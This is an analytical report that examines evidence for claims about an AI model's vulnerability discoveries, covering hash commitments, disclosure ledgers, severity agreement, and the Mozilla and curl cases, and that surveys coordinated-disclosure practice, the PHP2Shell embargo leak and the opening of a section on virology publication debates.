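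A commitment proves very little until Anthropic opens it, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Opening one shows that Anthropic had the document in April, so it can't have copied the finding from someone who published it in June. Other researchers can then check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. But they can't tell how much of the work the model did unless the document includes a record of the run. This matters for the browser exploits, because Anthropic's staff worked with the model to make some of them more severe.

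Anthropic also chose which documents to hash. The 15 files seem to cover about 12 findings, since some flaws have both a report and an exploit. Even if all of the findings prove correct, they can't confirm a claim about thousands. Only two of the files contain browser exploits, which is probably too few to support the claim that the model exploited every major browser.

Carlini and colleagues promised to open each commitment within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For anything reported by 7 April, that period ended on 20 August at the latest. Anthropic was still reporting some of the flaws, and the post doesn't give the report dates, so outsiders can't work out the other deadlines.

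Anthropic's later disclosures don't show whether it kept the promise. In May it launched a public ledger of commitments, but the ledger uses a different hash function, SHA-3-512, so its entries can't be matched with the 15 from April. Some entries resemble flaws described in the April post. For example, that post described a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor (a program that runs simulated computers) written in a language designed to prevent memory errors. The ledger now includes a flaw in Firecracker, which fits that description, but only the original file could prove that it's the same flaw.

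### A ledger with thousands of entries

Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings on a dashboard whose ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Committing to so many findings in advance makes it harder to show only the successes, as long as outsiders can see what happened to the rest.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence for such claims. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's ledger about five months after the Glasswing project began. Anthropic had marked 202 of the 2,736 entries as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, took these counts as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

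A withdrawn entry does not always mean a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new hash. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the public sees only the hash and a date, so readers can't tell a corrected typo from a false alarm. Anthropic could fix this by giving a reason for every withdrawal, which would not help attackers.

The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the day Anthropic published the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by then.

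The rules for revealing ledger entries were also unclear. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten findings that were still secret after 90 days. Anthropic's policy promised details after 90 days or a fix, whichever came first, but elsewhere it described a 45-day wait after a fix and allowed extensions. The ten findings were late under the first rule but not necessarily under the 90-plus-45-day limit in the April post. The ledger also lacked the most prominent flaw from April, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic has since added it.

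### From 198 reports to thousands

By April, Anthropic's security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of thousands of flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews, but that number isn't a serious problem in itself. If the 198 had been a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, whether the model had found two thousand flaws or twenty thousand.

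But the sample wasn't random. Anthropic sent contractors the findings it considered most severe, and these may have been unusually clear. The post also doesn't give the agreement for each severity level, so readers can't tell how many of the flaws the model rated critical were in fact critical. It doesn't give the number of false alarms among the 198 reports either. Carlini and colleagues explain that a tool can confirm memory errors almost perfectly, but that no such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. A low rate of false alarms for memory errors may therefore not apply to the other findings.

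Agreement within one level is a particularly weak test. There are four levels (critical, high, medium and low), so a model that rated every flaw "high" would be within one level of the right answer unless the flaw was low. In the November ledger, rating every flaw "high" would have scored 97.1%, compared with Claude's 97.9%. Exact agreement is more informative, because always answering "high" would have scored 65% and Claude scored 88%.

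Later checks produced very different results, depending on which findings they included.

| When and by whom | Findings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April, contractors | 198 reports | 89% had the same severity rating |
| May, mostly outside security firms | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were real and still rated high or critical |
| About five months in, maintainers | Ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3% |
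| November, outside security firms | 1,868 findings in the ledger | 88.0% had the same severity rating |

The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks. They are hard to reconcile with the April sample, in which no more than 11% of ratings could have been wrong. In May, 28% of the findings were real but below high severity, and another 9% were not real. The April reports were probably easier to rate, or the later reviewers were stricter.

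The November table looks better still, but it covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, so findings that the firms rejected or downgraded were probably less likely to reach the ledger. Even among the findings in the ledger, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. High overall agreement can therefore hide poor agreement on the most serious flaws.

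The claim of thousands nevertheless held up fairly well. By May, the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 they had checked. Anthropic applied that 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the unchecked findings at the same rate. If they confirmed only one in five of the other 4,450, the total would still be about 2,000. These figures support "thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws", but they don't show how many the model had found by 7 April or that thousands were critical.

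### Fixed flaws as stand-ins

Carlini and colleagues also described flaws that maintainers had fixed. The most serious was the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, which let anyone on the internet take complete control of some servers. The model found it and wrote the exploit with no human help after the initial instructions. Outsiders could check the flaw and the fix, so the published details are much stronger evidence than a hash.

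It was also an easy target in some respects, because the usual defences did not apply to that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues say that the zero-day exploits they could discuss were the simplest. Readers might reasonably conclude that the secret exploits were better, but they could not check Anthropic's claim.

Publishing a flaw also doesn't show who or what found it. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, at first questioned whether Mythos Preview had found the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini wrote to the blogger to confirm that it had, and the blogger corrected the post. The blogger still objected that an outside company had used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues had mentioned this, but noted that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance.

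To show what the model could do against harder targets, Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 N-days, or publicly known flaws, in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and exploited more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues published detailed accounts of the two exploits that they thought best showed its ability. Fixes for these two flaws had been available for over a year, and the exploits needed a permission that most well-protected machines disable, so publishing them was less risky than publishing an exploit for a new flaw.

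The two accounts show how good the model's best work was, while "more than half of 40" is better evidence of how often it succeeded. Contamination is a concern for both. In a few attempts on known Linux flaws, the model referred to other people's published exploit guides. Carlini and colleagues argue that memory can't explain the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days. But most of those exploits were secret, and the N-day examples were supposed to stand in for them, so using the secret exploits to defend the N-day examples is circular.

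A good solution would be to let a few independent specialists examine the secret exploits under a confidentiality agreement. They could publish their judgment of the exploits' difficulty and the model's role without naming the software.

### Confirmation by others

Project Glasswing partners could check the model on their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic says its staff and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in total by 22 May.

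These are useful reports from people who knew the code, but the partners counted and rated flaws differently, and most readers couldn't check the results. Until May, the programme's rules also limited what partners could share. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic then let them discuss their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

Outside tests, such as AISI's cyber ranges and the academic benchmarks, show that the model is good at attacks. This makes the secret findings more plausible but doesn't confirm any particular flaw. XBOW, a security company, praised the model's results on its own web-hacking benchmark. That benchmark is private, and Epoch AI couldn't get further details about it, so readers have to take XBOW's result on trust, much as they do Anthropic's.

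Maintainers are the best judges of individual flaws because they know how people use the software. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Schneier, commenting on Anthropic's May update, found it odd that so few flaws had fixes. Anthropic had already given its reasons in the update: most reports were recent, some fixes appeared without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down.

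That explanation is reasonable, and a missing fix is only weak evidence against a report. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings (63%) directly to maintainers without outside review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The figure "5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed" therefore counts reports sent, and nobody yet knows how many of them describe real vulnerabilities.

The dashboard's largest number, 37,966, counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude models produced, before anyone checked whether it was a real flaw. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those to be real, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't plan to fix. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure.

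### Mozilla's 271 bugs and three CVEs

Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had helped it find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox 150. But its security notices credited Anthropic with only three CVEs, so a reader might have thought the other 268 bugs weren't real.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the two numbers measure different things. Mozilla's staff group many of the bugs they find themselves under one shared CVE. The CVEs that credit Anthropic cover bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier, none of which were among the 271.

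| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 271 | Bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 |
| 316 | Bugs under the three shared CVEs for Firefox 150 (154, 55 and 107), including some that Mozilla found by other means |
| 423 | All security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, including 41 from outside reporters |
| 3 | CVEs that credit Anthropic for its earlier reports |

One CVE can therefore stand for 154 bugs, while one FreeBSD finding in Anthropic's ledger has two CVEs. This weakens the argument that the scarcity of CVEs showed the claims were exaggerated. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly mentioned Glasswing. The search showed that very little evidence was public, but it couldn't show how many flaws the model had found, because most were secret and some would never get their own CVE.

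Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives the high rating to bugs with certain kinds of memory error because it assumes that an attacker might be able to exploit them with enough effort, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone had a working exploit. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. An attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs to get past Firefox's defences.

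Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it opened 12 of them early so that outsiders could judge their quality. Other companies could do the same. Mozilla tried to include different parts of the browser and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. A random sample would have been better evidence of what the typical bug was like, though Mozilla would have had to leave out any report too dangerous to publish.

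The 271 bugs are weaker evidence of how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models. Anthropic pointed out that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had since built its own scaffold and run it on many machines at once. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better ways of using them, and the two totals aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

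### One flaw in curl

The sceptics' best-known example is Mythos Preview's scan of the data transfer tool curl, which produced five findings. After a few hours of work, the maintainers confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counted all four as false positives, so the error rate can depend on whether an ordinary bug counts as an error.

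curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than the AI tools that the project had already used. He also wrote that this was just one project, that the model might do better elsewhere, and that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older ones. People who quote only the word "marketing" leave out most of his view.

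The Mythos scan missed flaws in curl that other people and tools could find, so it would be wrong to conclude from the scan that curl had almost none left. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, which people had found in a community effort after the scan. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026. This is good evidence that a single scan by Mythos Preview isn't thorough, though a longer search might have found more.

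curl later joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November it sent the maintainers 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what they decided:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw that it warned about.

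The service identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). A headline could give either number as the service's accuracy. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that the service labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He also noted that the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% partly reflects the new standard. Stenberg didn't know which model the service used, so the result isn't a test of Mythos Preview.

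The example also helps explain why maintainers were less impressed by Anthropic's findings even though outside firms confirmed 94% of them. A maintainer may agree with a security firm that a bug is real but consider it too unlikely to matter.

### Small models and known answers

AISLE, a startup with its own AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, raised another objection. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. flyingpenguin cites this as a successful reproduction in 8 of 8 cases. If small models can find the same flaws, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview would be harder to justify.

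Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a small model correctly flags 90% of flawed functions but also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If testers show it only the five flawed functions, it will flag four or five and look excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it will also flag about 1,000 sound functions, and an expert will have to check every flagged function to find the four or five real flaws.

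A fair replication would therefore give the small model the same starting point as Mythos Preview and count its false alarms. Anthropic narrowed the search by having Mythos Preview rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigning each run one file to focus on. Someone could do the same with a cheap model, and the small model that Riegler and colleagues tested found planted flaws when its scaffold handled most of the task. Mythos Preview still had to find the flaw within the file and prove that it was real.

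Flaws that nobody had already located are better evidence for AISLE's position. Its tool found six of curl's CVEs in 2026, including a 25-year-old flaw that was among the 18 fixed after the Mythos scan. Garrity also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Across the ledger, he counted 18 published findings that maintainers had fixed before they received Anthropic's report. Other people and tools could evidently find some of the same flaws. This does not show that they could turn those flaws into exploits as well as Mythos Preview could, which is where Epoch AI found the clearest improvement.

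### Better models or more searching

Epoch AI pointed out that the sharp rise in published vulnerabilities in April and May may partly reflect more spending on the search, not just a better model. The total depends on how many runs people pay for and how many new flaws each run finds.

By May, the organisations that Epoch AI tracked were publishing about 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in 2025. They could have achieved the same increase with an older model by making 3.6 times as many runs, if each run had been equally productive. They would probably have needed more, because later runs tend to find the same flaws again. Anthropic's offer of free use makes that much extra searching plausible.

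Partners' accounts have the same weakness. The security company Palo Alto Networks said AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Its claim covered several leading models, including OpenAI's, and left out how much the work cost. CVE counts also depend on how each organisation groups its bugs. A company that followed Mozilla's practice might add only a few CVEs for hundreds of extra bugs.

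An equal-budget test could separate the two explanations. A company would take one version of its software, set aside the flaws it already knew about, and give an older model and Mythos Preview the same scaffold and budget. Reviewers would judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. If the older model found 40 real flaws for $50,000 and Mythos Preview found 50, most of a threefold rise in discoveries would have to come from extra searching. The company could publish those totals and the number of false alarms immediately, and keep every flaw secret until it had a fix.

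## How security researchers decide when to publish a flaw

A company that keeps its model's findings secret must decide when to publish them. Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. Some want to keep dangerous details secret, while others want to publish everything immediately. Most large organisations now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

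### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made a well-known case for secrecy in October 2001, just after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through Microsoft's software. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, he argued that researchers had helped the worms' authors by publishing exploit details. Administrators can install a fix without knowing how to carry out the attack, so he thought the details mainly helped attackers.

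Culp wanted researchers to report flaws privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, which would then publicly announce each flaw together with a fix. This works only if vendors act without public pressure, and many people doubted that Microsoft would. The hostile eWeek editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused the company of blaming others for its own mistakes.

Bruce Schneier replied to Culp in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he defended full disclosure, the practice of making all the details of a flaw public. He argued that the case for secrecy wrongly assumes that attackers can't find flaws on their own and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about. If he is right, secrecy leaves users exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw and gives the vendor little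 reason to fix it quickly.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) offered a correction to this argument. Vendors act because of the threat of disclosure, which can work before anyone publishes anything. A deadline uses this threat while giving the vendor time to prepare a fix.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, announced in October 2000 that it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the 45-day rule.

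Critics attacked the policy from both sides. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting helped attackers because "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but he acknowledged that no policy could satisfy both sides.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix each one it finds. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing its report, so that users can install the fix. The team states this rule with each report (Google Project Zero, 2019).

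Suppose the team reports a flaw on day 0. If the vendor fixes it on day 20, the team publishes the details on day 50. If the fix arrives on day 85, the team publishes them on day 115. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway. This rewards vendors that meet the deadline, because their users have a month to update before attackers can read the full report.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it also publicly announces each report within about a week of making it. Each notice names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, includes a flaw in "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

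Willis (2025), announcing Project Zero's trial of early notices, explained that many products contain components from other companies. A chip maker may fix its driver months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update, leaving the phone's owner exposed until then. With an early notice, the phone maker knows to expect a fix. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers can also learn from a notice which product to search, which mattered less when searching took an expert months.

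### What disclosure does to fixes and attacks

There is good evidence that disclosing a flaw makes vendors fix it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how long vendors took to fix flaws, using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a fix at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For example, a 2% daily chance would rise to almost 5%, cutting the median wait from about 34 days to about 14. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

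It is harder to tell whether publicity causes attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data from honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. On average, public flaws with a fix attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without one.

When the researchers took timing into account, they found that the change in attacks after a fix depended on whether the flaw was already public. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when the fix was the first public sign of a flaw, but a fix reduced attacks when the flaw was already known. A likely reason is that attackers learn about a secret flaw from its fix, while fixing a known flaw mostly leaves them with fewer targets. The decoys recorded attempted attacks, many of which would have failed against an updated computer, so more attacks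 did not necessarily mean more harm.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) analysed data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew 2 to 100,000 times. But the attacks before disclosure had lasted 312 days on average, so the lack of disclosure had not protected the victims. Culp could cite the surge and Schneier the 312-day average, but neither figure shows what happens when researchers disclose a flaw that no attacker knew about.

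The form of the released information matters too. In *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh traced three flaws through incident reports to CERT/CC. Break-ins became widespread after someone released a script that automated the attack, and they continued long after fixes were available. Three cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they suggest that a ready-made exploit is much more dangerous than a description of the flaw.

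These studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. One measured how fast vendors released fixes, two counted attacks, and one tracked successful break-ins. "Disclosure" could mean publishing a description, a fix or a finished tool. Nobody randomly assigned flaws to be secret or public, so some of the differences may reflect which flaws researchers chose to publish. The studies support using deadlines to speed up fixes, but they don't show which deadline leads to the least total harm. That depends on how quickly users install a fix and how many attackers already know about the flaw, and both have changed since then.

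### When disclosure helps defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why secrecy seems sensible to soldiers but foolish to many programmers. He asked how much disclosing a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Publish, as open-source programmers do | Share with selected defenders |
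| **Helps defenders little** | Publishing makes little difference | Keep secret, as armies do |

The location of an unfixed flaw usually belongs in the top right cell, because the maintainer needs it to write a fix and an attacker could use it to break in. In coordinated disclosure, researchers therefore first tell only the people who can help fix the flaw. Once most users have installed the fix, the same details belong in the top left cell, because they help attackers much less and can teach other programmers to avoid the mistake.

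The hard part is choosing whom to tell before publication. A larger group can protect more systems but is more likely to leak the details. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Anthropic relaxed its limits on what Mythos partners could share, amid concern in Congress that such limits could hinder wider defensive efforts.

Swire also argued that hiding a defence is less useful when attackers can attack many times, learn from each attempt and tell others. A hidden trap on a battlefield, for example, may surprise only the first soldiers who reach it. Attackers can usually do all three with software, since they can test an exploit on their own copy thousands of times without anyone noticing. Swire therefore expected secrecy to be less useful for software than for physical defences. Secrecy works better when defenders change the system between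 attacks, because what attackers learned earlier stops being useful.

AI affects several parts of this decision. A model can make thousands of attempts for the price of one expert's time, and the skills of the best exploit developers can spread without those developers teaching anyone. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they then have to get each fix to everyone who runs the software.

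### Fixes that reveal flaws, and flaws with many finders

Attackers have long compared old and new versions of programs to find the flaw that a fix repairs, but turning that flaw into an exploit took skill and time. The AI model Mythos Preview took about two hours, on average, for the V8 flaws where it got past the sandbox. Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the details. This still keeps them from less capable attackers, but it can't give users a month's head start over someone with such a model.

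VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* avoids this problem by treating any published fix as a public disclosure. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, and the policy gives defenders a full description when they may need it most. However, attackers who could not have worked out the flaw from the fix also get the description.

The other change is that several people may find the same flaw within weeks. Estimates from before modern AI suggested that this was fairly uncommon. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws in a private collection of exploits within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 15% to 20% for reported flaws in widely used software. If rediscovery is spread evenly over the year, someone else has about a 1% to 5% chance of finding a flaw kept secret for 90 days.

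The chance that someone else finds the same flaw rises quickly when many people search with similar tools. If others have a 1% chance of finding it each day, someone will do so within 30 days about 26% of the time, and within 90 days about 60% of the time. This is the best argument for shorter deadlines, but it assumes that maintainers can write a fix faster when they have less time. If they can't, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker an unfixed flaw.

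### The leak before the PHP fixes

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, tested coordinated disclosure under these conditions. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and every possible fix had serious drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team could not reach the consensus it needed, so work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

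In July 2026, the security company Calif began an audit through an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August, Calif showed that the old flaw allowed code execution, and OpenAI reported the same root cause the same day. On 24 August, the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it. Fixing the flaw had been the security staff's top priority since 11 August, which fits Schneier's view that vendors neglect a flaw until someone makes them take it seriously. But a private report with a working exploit was enough, and nobody had to publish the details.

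The fix needed weeks of coordination because the PHP project distributes source code, which others package for their own users. Linux distributors and cloud hosts had to prepare updates, while companies that filter web traffic prepared rules to block attacks (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Close to 100 vendors joined the embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set time. They planned to release everything on 22 October, but the secret began to leak before then.

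| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the same flaw that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers appear online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it, but copies spread |
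| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation waited to release the fixes after the leak began because distributors were still packaging them and many users would have had no easy way to update. The delay gave attackers some hours of warning, but an immediate release would also have given them the code changes.

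Chainguard's early release caused the most bitter dispute. Barnes sets out both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company released early because it had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that those vendors had reported only attempts to exploit the flaws, not confirmed working exploits. The two men also disagree about whether Lorenc told the right people. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that probing alone can't justify ending an embargo because someone is always probing.

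Amazon's evidence complicates Barnes's argument. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) both date the first attempted attack to four days before the fixes and three days before the CVE numbers appeared, so the public leak can't have prompted it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. But the attempt may not have succeeded, so the Foundation could still be right that it knew of no working exploit.

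Even if attackers already knew about the flaw, releasing the fix six hours early was probably a mistake. It protected people who could use Chainguard's version immediately, but it also let attackers study the fix while other distributors' users waited for theirs. If there was evidence of attacks, it would have been better to ask the whole group to release early.

Lorenc says that Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard had learned only that something was coming, which is about as much as a Project Zero notice reveals. An AI company that announces a critical flaw in a named product before the fix may therefore give away more than it intends. However, this is one company's account of its own success, and Lorenc doesn't say how many other serious flaws a similar search would turn up. Calif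 and OpenAI's simultaneous reports are also weaker evidence of chance rediscovery than they seem, since both were examining PHP around the same time as part of a push to secure it.

### After the fixes

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Attack attempts increased soon after the release, but by 30 October Whittaker had seen no initial wave of mass break-ins. He concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, thought the disclosure had been a model of cooperation until it broke down at the end.

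The embargo probably helped, but the lack of a disaster doesn't prove it. Whittaker also noted that the flaws were hard to exploit, and some sites had protected themselves by going offline. Many systems remained at risk. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) used versions the project no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

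Press accounts gave very different impressions of the damage. In early November, the headline on *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Some supposed exploits that circulated during the leak were also misleading. Volker Dusch, a PHP Foundation engineer, told Barnes that several he checked worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. A screenshot of a successful attack is poor evidence unless others can see what the target was.

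### The debate over shorter deadlines

Anthropic has decided that 90 days is too long for the flaws its models find, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for reports from 1 January 2027. The company aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once a fix is out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another seven if the flaw is under attack.

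Once a fix exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details. Until then, it can list just a hash of the report in its public ledger. The company may shorten the wait if the details are already public or lengthen it if the fix is unusually hard to install.

Other organisations have chosen very different periods. VulnCheck normally allows 120 days and refuses extensions, but cuts the period to seven days if attackers are using the flaw. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI's policy for flaws in other people's software, leaves timelines open-ended by default.

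The PHP case shows how much the choice of rule could matter. The table applies each organisation's normal rule to this serious flaw, which was reported on 11 August and fixed 71 days later, on 21 October.

| Rule | When details become public | Is there a fix by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 10 September, or 24 September with an extension | No |
| CERT/CC | 25 September | No |
| VulnCheck | 21 October, when the fix appears | Yes |
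| Project Zero | 20 November, 30 days after the fix | Yes |

Anthropic and CERT/CC would probably have made an exception. Anthropic's policy allows one for exceptionally complex fixes, and the PHP fix would surely have qualified. But exceptions weaken the threat of publication that makes a deadline work. If maintainers expect Anthropic to wait whenever a fix is difficult, a 30-day deadline will mainly put pressure on those with easy fixes.

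The number of reports is a further difficulty, because a shorter deadline can't make volunteers work faster when they already have more reports than they have time to handle. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In June, VulnCheck counted 168 of Anthropic's findings that would reach the old 90-day deadline within the next 30 days.

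Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this burden. The company promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to include a suggested fix where it can. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, it aims to pass the finding to an outside coordinator. These measures may do more for users than the 30-day deadline, because a deadline protects them only if someone has time to write and distribute the fix.

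## How virology has handled the publication of dangerous methods

A deadline for publishing a software flaw only makes sense if someone can write a fix. Virologists have had to decide whether to publish ways of making a virus more dangerous when no fix existed and perhaps none was possible. In their best-known dispute, over bird flu in 2011 and 2012, they had to decide after the experiments were finished.

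### Two flu papers and an advisory board

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people, probably through contact with birds. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them (59%) fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virus did not spread steadily between people, but health officials feared it might evolve to do so.

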